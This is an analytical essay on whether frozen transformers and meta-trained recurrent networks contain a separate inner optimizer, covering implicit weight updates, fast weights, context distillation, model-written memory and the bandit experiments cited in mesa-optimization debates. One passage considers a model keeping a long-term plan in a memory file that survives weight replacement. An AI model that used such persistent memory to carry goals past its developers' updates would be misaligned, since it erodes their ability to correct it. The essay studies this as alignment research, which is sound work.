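The simple derivation covers one layer and omits the direct path that adds a token's existing activations to attention's output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the identity to every token position, every layer, and the arrangement of direct paths and normalization in standard transformers. The extension needs a second patch, to the constants that the feed-forward network adds at its end. In a test on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the loss calculated from the patched weights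 closely matched the ordinary loss.

Many current models, including the Gemma and Llama families, have no such constants. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, changed a list of scaling factors instead. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 models with one and four billion weights for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, as a slightly annoyed robot would give it. They then removed the prompt, patched every layer, and recomputed the patches for each new token. The patched models reproduced the original probabilities almost exactly, although the simplest version of the formula is unstable when numbers are stored at low precision.

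### Equivalence without learning

The derivation doesn't refer to a task or an error. The example specified only attention's outputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the patch would have been the same whether the context was a set of solved problems, a shopping list or a string of random characters. Dherin and colleagues state that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model. It also holds when the context makes the prediction worse.

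The paper also describes this as a learning process. If the context tokens arrive one at a time, each changes the patch, so $W$ appears to move through a series of values. Each move has the form of a gradient step on a loss that changes from token to token. However, the paper acknowledges that any series of additions can be written this way, so even a turnstile's counter could be described as doing gradient descent. The gradient here measures how much a token changed attention's output. If one token moves that output from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the next moves it back, the second step undoes the first, and neither step need have reduced any error.

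Dherin and colleagues show that the steps become gradient steps on a least-squares loss when linear attention has suitable weights, similar to those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The claim that the model optimizes therefore depends on whether it has such weights, because the identity alone does not make the steps gradient descent.

In one of their experiments, on transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit patches reduced the error much as fine-tuning the same weights did, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions. This is evidence about those trained models, but Deutch and colleagues' findings suggest the comparison should also be made with an untrained one. In another experiment, they replaced attention with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size. The identity still held, but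 the implicit patches did not stabilize as the context grew. They suggest this is why such networks are worse at in-context learning. If the identity holds for both good and bad learners, it cannot explain why a model learns.

The patches are also derived from the activations. Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model on the full context, record the activations at every layer, and then work out which patches would have produced them. They point out that infinitely many patches would work, and that in theory one could put the whole effect of the context into the last layer. There is therefore no single set of "effective weights" to discover.

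The result of the timescale criterion depends on how the model is described. Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can describe it as fixed weights reading a context, or as changing weights with no context. $W$ never updates on the first description and updates once per token on the second. A defender of the criterion can fairly insist on describing what the hardware actually does, and Dherin and colleagues would agree that the hardware never computes these weight changes, which is why they call them implicit. But the criterion then tests how engineers chose to store an adaptation, and they can store the same one in several ways.

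### Fast weights

Some networks do change a set of weights as they read. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a slow network, which gradient descent trains in the usual way, with a fast one whose weights the slow network writes while it processes its input. These are called fast weights. In the simplest version, the slow network produces a key $k$ and a value $v$ for each item and adds their product to a matrix $S$:

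$$S \leftarrow S + v k^{\top}$$

The network reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query $q$. The result is linear attention, by the same algebra that Dai and colleagues used to rewrite attention as a weight update. Schlag and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that linear attention is equivalent to fast weights. In the regression example, where the context contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), a fast-weight layer adds $2 \times 1$ and $4 \times 2$ and keeps only the total, 10. An attention layer keeps both examples and computes the sum when the query arrives, which gives the same prediction.

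Whether the number 10 is a weight or an activation depends on whether we classify it by its origin or by its use. It comes from the input while the trained weights stay fixed, so it is an activation by the definitions used so far. But it also multiplies later inputs, as a weight does, and a program could store it in the same kind of array. There is less choice with softmax attention, because no matrix of fixed size gives exactly the same results for every context, so the model has to keep the keys and values themselves.

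Adding products has a drawback. If the pair (1, 2) occurs twice, $S$ becomes 4, and the key 1 then retrieves 4 instead of 2. Schlag and colleagues used a rule that corrects the stored value instead of adding to it:

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the first occurrence sets $S$ to 2, and the second changes nothing because the error $v - Sk$ is already zero. Each update is a gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2$, with $\beta$ as the learning rate.

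Test-time training layers generalize the idea. Each layer's state is the parameters of a small model, which the layer trains by gradient steps on incoming tokens while the rest of the network stays frozen. MesaNet, a 2025 design from von Oswald and colleagues that builds on the mesa-layer, goes further by running several steps of a fast iterative solver at each token to solve the layer's least-squares problem.

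In designs like these, engineers wrote the procedure and its loss into the layer, so nobody has to infer gradient descent or least squares from a trained model's behaviour. We know from the update rule that the layer optimizes something, regardless of how fast it updates.

The same steps can also run at very different speeds. Two attention layers can carry out two steps of gradient descent on the regression example within one forward pass. A training program could apply the same steps to an ordinary weight a day apart. The data, loss and results would be the same, but the updates would fall on opposite sides of any boundary between fast and slow under the criterion.

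### Moving a context into the weights

A fast adaptation in the activations can also end up in the weights. The exact patches of Dherin and colleagues are of little use for this, since each fits only one token. They therefore look for a single "thought patch" that works tolerably for many tokens. They calculate the exact patches for a sample of tokens and choose the one matrix that comes closest to reproducing all their effects.

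In the two-dimensional example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) combines the patches for both tokens, and adding it to the weights gives (3, 1) in each case. But attention's output for a third token might be (1, 1) with or without the context. The right answer for that token is still (3, 1), whereas the patched weights give (6, 2). One fixed patch cannot in general reproduce attention, because attention lets a context affect some tokens and not others.

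Dherin and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, with samples of 1 to 100 queries. Larger samples brought the patched model closer to the original on 100 queries outside the sample. The test is modest, but the aim is to carry the context in the model's weights so that it doesn't need to keep the text or its keys and values.

Context distillation pursues the same aim by ordinary training. A developer runs the model with a context $C$, records its next-token probabilities for many inputs $x$, and trains a copy to give the same probabilities without $C$:

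$$\min_{\theta'} \sum_x D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x),\; p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $\theta$ is the original model's weights, and $\theta'$ is the copy's weights. If $C$ is an instruction to answer in French, the trained copy answers in French without being told to. It does so in every conversation until someone retrains it, whereas the instruction affected only one conversation.

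Distillation transfers what the model learned from the context, but not the procedure it used to learn it. A copy trained to predict with a slope of 2 no longer has to fit a line, so an observer might not notice on that task if training has damaged its ability to adapt. But a copy with that damage will fail on a context with a slope of −1.

| Method | Where the adaptation is stored | When it changes | What ends it |
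|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | A growing list of keys and values | At every token | The end of the context |
| Fast weights | A matrix of fixed size | At every token | Overwriting, or the end of the context |
| Test-time training | The parameters of a small model inside a layer | At every token or group of tokens | Overwriting, or the end of the context |
| Thought patch | A fixed change to the trained weights | Once per context | Removal of the patch |
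| Context distillation | The trained weights | During further training | Later training |

If a difference in speed were enough to make a second agent, distilling a context into the weights would remove that agent or merge it with the first, even though an observer might see the same behaviour before and after.

### History and recurrence

So far the fast side of the boundary has been whatever attention computes from the context. In the equations for $x$ and $\theta$, the slow part and the fast part each have a state that every step revises. It is doubtful that an ordinary transformer has a fast state in this sense, because later tokens never revise its keys and values, which are only a cache of what the model could recompute from the text.

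Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem in 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3. Earlier claims that a network had learned a learning procedure were about recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, which could store knowledge gained from experience in their activations and carry it from one step to the next. GPT-3 has no such channel, which seemed to make an inner learner much less plausible. Demski then questioned his own argument, asking why the lack of recurrence should count against an inner learner if GPT-3 reconstructs from the text, at every step, whatever a recurrent network would have remembered, and performs as well.

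Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued that there is no real difference between a history and a recurrence. A recurrent state is a lossy function of the history, so a large and deep enough network that can see the full history can compute it too. He pointed out that a version of GPT-3 that could read only one token at a time could not adapt to anything, and neither could a recurrent network that lost its state. He thought it made little difference whether the computation runs along the sequence or up through the layers.

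Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that this is true with unlimited computing power and false without it. Her counterexample was a zero-sum game between two players. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits, $x$. Player B then announces a string $y$, and after that a string $z$. The payoff depends on a known one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is believed to be such a function. If $y \neq f(z)$, A receives the full reward of 1. If $y = f(z)$, A receives only the fraction of bits on which $x$ and $z$ agree.

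B's best strategy is to choose $z$ at random, announce $f(z)$ and then reveal $z$, which holds A to one half on average. A recurrent network can keep $z$ in its state between the two announcements, but a transformer can't, because after the first announcement its history contains only $y = f(z)$, and it would have to reverse $f$ to recover $z$. Using the same $z$ in every game doesn't help, since an opponent who knows this can write down the same string.

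Gwern objected that the transformer could recompute whatever the recurrent network had computed. Kosoy answered that it could not recompute a random choice unless that choice had been recorded. She then conceded that this is easy to fix by including random bits in the transformer's input. With those bits, the history contains everything that determined $z$, so the model can recompute it. She accepted that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this respect.

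The concession seems right, and it shows that recurrence was contributing a record of something the visible history leaves out. Recomputing may still not work as well in practice, because Gwern's argument needs a deep enough network. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why depth can run out. Suppose a model has to track something that changes with each input, so that the new state depends on the old state and the latest item, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. Activations only move upward through the layers, so if $s_{t-1}$ first exists after layer 10, the earliest place for $s_t$ is layer 11. A 96-layer network that computed one update per layer would run out of layers after at most 96 updates.

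A network can often take a shortcut. To follow a ball under three cups through eight swaps, it can combine the swaps in pairs, then the pairs, then the results, which takes three rounds instead of eight. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of problems like this, the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Running the same layers several times, a popular way to add depth, raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

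Even when the network is deep enough, the lower layers that process the next token cannot use a state computed in higher layers. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes his fishing pole to the bank. One model they discuss identified this as a river bank only in its deeper layers. At later tokens, the early layers still associated "bank" with money, and the model could then output that he would probably find a cash machine there. They note that newer models make this mistake much less often.

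A frozen transformer has a growing record of text and a limited ability to work out, repeatedly, what follows from it. Whether to call that a fast state is partly a matter of words, but a criterion based on timescale has to specify which component is the fast one. If it is the computation within each forward pass, it starts afresh at every token, apart from cached values it could recompute. If it is the text, it is the model's input, and calling it an optimizer would be odd.

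### When the model writes its own memory

Demski's last point in the exchange was that the practical difference is one of control, since a recurrent network's own computation determines what stays in its memory, whereas GPT-3 had no control over its history. The contrast is weaker for generated text, because the software adds each token the model produces to the context. But those tokens are also output, which limits their use as private notes, and a user could supply or edit any part of the history.

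*From GPT to AGI*, an online post, describes how AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, let the player pin text that stayed in the context as the story went on. GPT-3 followed the goals in the pinned text but could not change it. The post proposed giving the model commands to write there itself, as a form of short- and medium-term memory.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is one way of doing this. It also eases the problem of depth, because a conclusion that first appears in a late layer becomes a token that the next forward pass reads at the first layer. Other systems go further and keep notes apart from the main text. The post *RecurrentGPT a loom type tool with a twist* describes a system by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues that writes long texts by prompting a language model to continue the text and update its notes for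 the next round. The notes work like a recurrent network's state, but are written in ordinary language.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a memory lets a model do something that a visible history does not. To host a game of Hangman, a model has to choose a word, keep it secret and answer guesses consistently. According to the paper, standard chat systems discard a model's private reasoning after each turn, so any word the model chose there is gone by the next guess.

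Baldelli and colleagues give a proof about a game like Kosoy's. Suppose the visible conversation is consistent with two words, "cat" and "car", and the player now guesses T. The rules require the answer yes for "cat" and no for "car". A model that sees only the conversation has the same probability of answering yes in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

The theorem is too strong as stated. A host whose weights made it choose "cat" in every game would always answer consistently without revealing the word, and so would meet both of the paper's formal conditions. The proof works only if the same host must also be able to have different secret words in two games with identical transcripts. That requirement is reasonable for a game, and it corresponds to Kosoy's requirement that $z$ be unpredictable. With it, the theorem's conclusion holds, because whatever differs between the two games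 has to be stored outside the transcript.

The researchers copied a conversation partway through into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. A consistent model should confirm the revealed word and reject the rest. In a similar test, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, questioned by a medical student. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, as did memory systems designed to retrieve facts from past conversations. Models with a private working memory did much better. These models keep a short text under headings for their goals and plans, important facts and current inferences, and the software gives the text back to them at the next turn.

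A model may not use a state it has stored. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 in its "thinking" mode to choose a number, and it chose 42 in its reasoning. When the user guessed 42, the model answered "lower", although they report that the chosen number was still part of its input. A written note like this can affect what the model does only through attention, as any other text does, whereas a recurrent state acts directly on the next step.

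Still, notes change the answer to Demski's objection. A model that writes its own memory has a persistent fast state that it can revise while its weights stay frozen. The policy then partly determines which facts survive from one turn to the next and what the model will be inclined to do later. A person can still read or edit the notes if the system allows it, so the model's control may be incomplete.

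The notes also don't have to be short-lived. A memory file can outlast the conversation, and if developers replace the model and give the new version the same file, it outlasts the old weights too, so the weights are no longer the slowest part of the system.

### Timescale as a necessary condition

Two optimizers may not need to run at different speeds to be separate. The reply to the example of two chess players restricted the criterion to optimizers that arise inside a larger process, but the one-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues come close to a counterexample even within that restriction. Suppose a developer takes such a layer, which already performs gradient descent on its context, and keeps training it with one small weight update per token. The weights now update as often as the keys and values. The layer can still take gradient steps on the in-context loss while training takes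 them on another loss. If these were two optimizers when the weights were frozen, it is hard to see why more frequent updates would make them one.

A defender could measure speed by how far the weights move instead of how often. With a low learning rate, they hardly move during a context, so a large difference in speed remains. This reply has some merit, because weights that moved far enough during a context would overwrite the procedure before it finished. In the earlier notation, the bound $\varepsilon M T$ on the movement of the parameters has to stay small over the time $T$ that the procedure takes.

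But that is a condition for running any procedure, whether or not it optimizes. A pocket calculator would not finish a sum if its wiring changed halfway through. The condition also applies only to the parts that encode the procedure, and when a model has written memory, some of those parts can be outside the weights. Suppose a model keeps a long-term plan in a file and revises it once a month, while developers replace the weights once a year. If the developers start replacing the weights every month, the weights and the plan change equally often. If they replace them every week, the weights change more often than the plan. Neither change adds or removes an optimizer, as long as each new version of the model can read the file and continues the plan.

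## A separate inner optimizer or the trained policy at work

Four years before GPT-3, two research groups froze the weights of small recurrent networks and found that the networks still improved at new tasks with practice. Both groups described this as a second learning algorithm that training had produced. Critics replied that the networks were only following the policy they had learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues took their closest example of a mesa-optimizer from this work. In-context learning in a frozen language model can be interpreted in the same two ways.

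### Slot machines and frozen weights

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks this way on bandit problems. A bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The player has to try the arms to learn which is best, but pulling a poor arm earns less reward on average than pulling the best one.

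Each problem in their first experiment had two arms, with payout probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and lasted 100 pulls. Before each pull, the network received its previous action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. Its activations carried over from pull to pull, and the researchers reset them when a new problem began. After 20,000 training problems, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new problems.

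They scored it by regret, the expected reward lost by choosing worse arms:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the payout probability of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm chosen at pull $t$. If the arms pay 75% and 25% of the time, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret. The frozen network had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and higher regret than Gittins indices, which are optimal for this problem. These results are for the best five of 100 training runs with different settings. The researchers chose the five using half of the test problems and scored them on the other half. Networks that did not receive the reward as an input performed at chance, so the improvement depended on feedback from the current problem.

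In another experiment, a bandit had eleven arms and the player had five pulls. Nine arms always paid 1 and one paid 5. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount showed which arm paid 5. Pulling it first and then switching to the arm that pays 5 earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other ten arms one by one earns 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and the best arm four times. Thompson sampling and UCB did not give up immediate reward for information in this way, and neither can use one arm's payout to learn about another arm.

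Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently trained recurrent networks in much the same way in *RL²*. In their description, a "slow" learning algorithm finds a "fast" one, the weights encode the fast algorithm, and the activations store its state. The table gives the average total reward in four of their bandit settings. The "best record" method always pulls the arm with the highest success rate so far.

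| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Best record | Gittins (approximate) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest setting, the network performed worse than the Gittins method. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched its performance. This kind of network could therefore represent a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

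### The argument for a second optimizer

A trained network can keep improving at a task after its weights are frozen. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, reason that the training algorithm cannot be responsible for this learning, so it must happen in the activations. The process in the activations tries out options, keeps track of rewards and improves its choices, as a reinforcement learning algorithm does, but it differs from the algorithm that trained the network. They conclude that training has created a second, independent learning algorithm, and they propose that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in the same way.

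Adam Scholl, who summarized this work for AI alignment researchers in 2020, went further and considered it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

Wang and colleagues' best evidence that the two algorithms differ comes from bandits whose payout probabilities change, slowly in some periods and quickly in others. A simple learner keeps an estimate $V$ of an arm's value and updates it after each reward $r$ by

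$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

A high $\alpha$ is better when conditions change quickly, because old rewards soon become irrelevant. The researchers fitted this rule to the frozen network's choices and found that $\alpha$ rose in volatile periods, as it does in people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility.

Wang and colleagues also point out that these values of $\alpha$ are orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate used in training, 0.00005. This comparison is not a direct measurement for the timescale criterion, because the two numbers have different units. $\alpha$ is the fraction of a prediction error that the learner corrects, while the training rate multiplies the gradient for each weight, so their ratio does not measure how many times faster one process is than the other. The response to volatility is better evidence, since the training rule had no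 such response built in.

So the learned procedure differs from the training procedure and can run without it. But this alone does not make it an optimizer in the 2019 sense, which requires an internal search.

### The argument from partial observation

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the experiments gave almost no evidence of such a search. He argued that when something relevant is hidden, as the best arm is in a bandit problem, a good policy has to choose actions using what it has observed so far. Reinforcement learning often finds good policies for the tasks it trains on, so we should expect the trained network to explore first and then settle on the better arm. Freezing the weights should not stop it, because the policy is in the weights. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and has to look at the ball to know where to move.

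The original papers contain most of this argument. Wang and colleagues define each action as a function of the whole history of the current problem, and describe the trained policy as fixed but "history-dependent". Duan and colleagues write that their set-up amounts to a decision problem with hidden information, which the training algorithm solves.

Laplace's rule shows how a fixed formula can improve with experience. If a coin has come up heads $s$ times in $n$ tosses, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

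$$\hat p = \frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

Before any tosses the forecast is 1/2. After one head it is 2/3, and after two heads 3/4. These are the best forecasts for someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely. Averaged over coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between the forecast and the true bias falls from 1/12 with no tosses to 1/72 after ten, even though the formula stays the same.

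The rule even has a learning rate that adapts. Rewriting it as an update gives

$$\hat p \leftarrow \hat p + \frac{1}{n+3}\,(x - \hat p)$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier tosses and $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The fraction that multiplies the error is 1/3 for the first toss, 1/4 for the second and 1/5 for the third. If someone recorded only the forecasts and fitted a learning rate to them, they would find that it declined with experience. A changing learning rate is therefore no sign of a second optimizer adjusting the first.

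Laplace's rule also accounts for much of the performance in the table. Duan and colleagues' "best record" method starts every arm with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so its success rates are the forecasts of Laplace's rule. With 5 arms and 100 pulls, it scores 24.9 more than random choice, and the trained network scores 28.8 more. A player can therefore get most of the improvement that looks like learning by counting wins and losses and picking the arm with the highest success rate.

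An even simpler method is optimal for another of Wang and colleagues' tasks. One arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the network had to discover which was which. A win on arm 1 or a loss on arm 2 triples the odds that arm 1 is better, and a loss on arm 1 or a win on arm 2 cuts them to a third. A player only has to keep a count, adding 1 when the odds rise and subtracting 1 when they fall, and choose arm 1 whenever the count is positive. The "learned reinforcement learning algorithm" for this task could be just this count and a check of its sign.

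There is some evidence that trained networks keep such summaries. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) hypothesize that the activations act as belief states, which record how likely each possible situation is given the observations so far. Their experiments support this hypothesis, and they conclude that one can view the networks as having learned to act optimally under partial observation.

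Shah's conclusion follows if a good policy would improve after its weights were frozen whether or not it searched internally. Suppose someone thinks inner search is 20% likely before seeing the experiment. If improvement is 95% likely both with and without search, observing it leaves that probability at 20%. If improvement is 99% likely with search and 90% likely without it, the probability of search rises only to about 22%.

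The weak point in Shah's argument is the assumption that training will find a good policy. Scholl noted that the researchers seemed surprised by the result, although all but one had co-authored earlier machine learning papers, and Shah accepted that this counted against his claim that the result was obvious. Training was also unreliable. In a harder task with images, 43% of the runs with the best architecture and settings reached top performance. The experiments showed that training could produce policies of this kind, but showed little about how they work inside.

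### Did the network plan?

Scholl answered that Wang and colleagues had tested the inner workings. Psychologists use a "two-step task" to distinguish planning from habit. The player chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. In each episode, one state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%.

Suppose the player takes action 2, happens to land in X, and wins. A model-free learner, which simply strengthens rewarded actions, will tend to repeat action 2. A model-based learner, which uses a model of how actions lead to states to plan ahead, will switch to action 1 because it is more likely to lead to X. The frozen network made the model-based choices, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Scholl thought this sounded like a description of search.

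However, the same choices can come from a table with four entries:

| What happened last time | Next action |
|---|---|
| Reward in X | 1 |
| No reward in X | 2 |
| Reward in Y | 2 |
| No reward in Y | 1 |

A player following this table switches after a rewarded rare transition and repeats the action after a rewarded common one, just as a planner would. It never looks ahead, because the entries already contain the structure of the task. Wang and colleagues likewise concede that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the pattern, and they suspect their own network works this way. They do not rule out planning in networks trained on more varied tasks, and cite work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate a planning method.

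Scholl also thought Duan and colleagues' network probably needed something one could reasonably call search to find targets in unfamiliar mazes so quickly. But an agent can search a maze by walking through it, without first comparing possible routes internally. A person can get out of many mazes without a map or plan by keeping one hand on the wall. The 2019 definition refers to internal search, and how well the agent finds the target does not show whether it searches internally.

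### Why the model has to do the work

Hubinger gave a reason to expect learning inside the model. If the right action depends on a calculation about what has happened in the current episode, either the model or the training algorithm must do that calculation. The training algorithm learns from an action only after the model has taken it and received the reward, which is too late to help choose it. So a model that acts well must do the calculation itself.

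Another participant in the discussion objected that training could update the weights after every step, so information from the first pull of a slot machine could reach the second through the weights. For bandits this seems right in principle, though small gradient steps would keep a running count slowly and clumsily. Hubinger's argument is stronger for language models, which he used as his example. A model has to infer from the prompt what the writer is trying to do before it predicts the next word, and no weight update happens in between. The objector agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense but doubted that it requires an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

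Hubinger's argument leaves open what kind of calculation the model does. Laplace's rule would meet his requirement if only a coin's frequency of heads mattered. Hubinger and Shah thought they were making the same point, and Hubinger agreed that the bandit results were not evidence about the networks' internal structure. So they disagreed less about whether those results revealed a mesa-optimizer than their different uses of the word "learning" suggest.

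### From rainy days to a general learner

Demski worried that a good enough policy might turn into a general learner by small steps. He imagined a model that predicts the weather in a usually sunny world where rain always lasts two days. After the first rainy day, the model predicts a second. Nobody would call this an inner learner, since the model is applying one fact it has learned about the weather.

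Next, suppose that rainy spells vary in length and that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. Seeing one rainy day then improves the frozen model's predictions for the following days, which resembles learning from a single example. If rain also becomes more likely the longer a spell has lasted, the model's confidence in rain will grow with each rainy day, just as the predicted probability of heads grows with each head under Laplace's rule. Performance on "the rainy-day task" then improves with the number of examples.

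Finally, the pattern itself may change over time. Rain and sun may alternate for a while, then follow a cycle of two rainy days and one sunny day, and then become random. To predict well, the model has to work out the current pattern from recent weather and notice when it changes. Demski thought such a model starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm, yet it could still be a very good model of the weather with no second model inside it.

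Demski suggested that at some point a general method of adapting may be easier to learn than all the particular cases. If each day has two possible outcomes, a table with an entry for every possible sequence of the last 10 days needs 1,024 entries, and one for the last 30 days needs more than a billion. A procedure that looks for repeating patterns can be much shorter. Demski thought a model that had learned such a general method might count as containing a mesa-optimizer, although the method need not involve search.

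Demski saw a meaningful but fuzzy distinction between a general learner and a good model of particular regularities, which includes task location. Shah thought the difference was one of degree, like that between warm and hot water, rather than a phase change like freezing. Evidence from transformers gives Demski some support. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) reports that models go from memorization to task identification and then to general learning, through what he calls phase transitions. If these transitions are as abrupt as the name implies, Demski's distinction corresponds to a change that happens during training. They do not show, however, that the more general way of learning involves search.

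### What would make the learner separate

Four kinds of evidence could help decide between the readings: performance outside the training distribution, reuse on new tasks, a mechanism that researchers can separate from the rest of the network, and an internal variable that controls what the network learns. Laplace's rule is a useful check on each, because it learns from data but is clearly not a second optimizer. Passing a test that Laplace's rule would also pass is therefore not enough to show that a network contains a second optimizer.

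Results outside the training distribution are mixed. Wang and colleagues' networks handled some changes in the bandits' payout probabilities. But networks trained on arms whose probabilities always added up to 1 did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms. The counter described earlier would have the same weakness. If the arms pay 40% and 20% of the time, it counts a loss on either arm as evidence for the other, so it keeps switching and spends about a quarter of its pulls on the worse arm, however long it plays.

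Duan and colleagues trained their maze network on small mazes, with two attempts at each. On new small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. With five attempts allowed, the average rose to 42.6 steps on the third and was 43.9 on the fifth. On larger mazes, the network also shortened its routes, from 180.1 steps to 151.8, but again did no better on later attempts. It used what it had found, but it stopped improving at about the point where its training episodes ended. This looks more like a policy fitted to two attempts than a general method for learning mazes.

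However, a failure of this kind would not rule out a separate optimizer, because gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails when the inputs are too large, as the experiments on small transformers showed. Success would not prove that one exists either, since Laplace's rule works for a coin of any bias, regardless of which coins its user has seen before.

A stricter test is whether a learner can be reused on new tasks. Kirsch distinguishes learners that adapt quickly to tasks similar to their training tasks from general-purpose ones, which, like algorithms designed by people, work on very different problems. A participant in the 2020 discussion gave the example of a network trained to turn a cube with a robot hand. It adapted within moments to hands with different physical properties, but it would be useless for a complex video game, whereas the algorithm that trained it could learn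 both tasks.

In Wang and colleagues' image task, choosing one of two pictures earned a reward throughout an episode. The networks had never seen the test pictures, but after one choice they always picked the rewarded one. They were applying a familiar rule to new pictures, which is much narrower than learning a new kind of task.

Kirsch's work includes recurrent networks that implement gradient descent in their activations, and he aims for learning algorithms that transfer to unfamiliar problems. If such an algorithm works on many tasks unlike those in training, it makes sense to describe it without mentioning its training tasks, as one would describe gradient descent. This is a good reason to call it an algorithm in its own right. But wide use does not establish that it involves an inner search or a goal. Laplace's rule, for example, is a formula that involves neither, and one can apply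 it to coins, rainfall or slot machines.

Slow and fast learning can use different mechanisms in the same brain region. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes experiments by Hattori and colleagues on animals learning which of several options currently produced a reward. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity there. This difference in mechanism is no reason to think that the region contained two agents.

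Freezing an artificial network's weights stops the slow process and leaves the fast one running, while removing its memory does the opposite. In a navigation task that Wang and colleagues discuss, a network with no recurrent state got no faster at returning to a goal it had already found. These tests show that the information about the current task is in the activations. To separate the learner from the policy, researchers would have to remove the part that learns and leave the ability to act intact, or move that part into another network and have it work there. Duan and colleagues say that their network is both the learner and the resulting policy, so it may have no separate learning part to remove.

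A more direct test would be to change an internal variable and observe the effect on later learning. Wang and colleagues found units that tracked volatility, but a unit can track a quantity without affecting the network's behaviour. An experiment could raise the volatility these units represent while keeping the rewards the same. If the network then gave more weight to its next few rewards, the variable would control how it learns as well as what it currently chooses.

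Laplace's rule would pass this test too. With no tosses, its forecast is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3. If someone changes the record to 9 heads in 18 tosses, the forecast is still 1/2, but the next head raises it only to 11/21, or about 0.52. The change makes the rule learn more slowly without altering its current forecast. So a variable like this would be good evidence of a learning process with its own state. To show that the process optimizes, researchers would need to find a variable that represents an objective, change it, and see the network choose options that score well on the new objective, which neither group tried.

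### Two descriptions of one computation

The two readings can both be true. Let $H_t$ be everything the network has observed in the current problem up to time $t$. The policy reading describes one fixed function from $H_t$ to an action. The learning reading splits that function into two steps:

$$h_t = U(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = A(h_t)$$

The state $h_t$ summarizes the history, $U$ updates it with the latest observation $o_t$, and $A$ chooses an action. With Laplace's rule, $h_t$ holds the counts of heads and tosses, $U$ adds the new toss, and $A$ computes a forecast from those counts. The computation is the same whether we call $U$ a learning algorithm that improves $A$'s choices or call $U$ and $A$ together a fixed policy.

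The literature often gives both descriptions together. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls the trained network a "free-standing" reinforcement learning algorithm and in the next sentence explains that it learns by conditioning on one more data point. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can in theory divide the method of Duan and colleagues into inner and outer learning stages, even though a single network represents the policy. Shah also accepted both descriptions and objected only to treating the bandit results as important new evidence.

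Much of the disagreement comes from the word "separate". Wang and colleagues mean that the learned procedure is separate from the training algorithm, and they are right, since it runs without that algorithm and behaves differently from it. But the claim that a frozen model contains a separate optimizer suggests that the optimizer is also separate from the policy. The bandit experiments don't support that, because the procedure learned in them is the policy.

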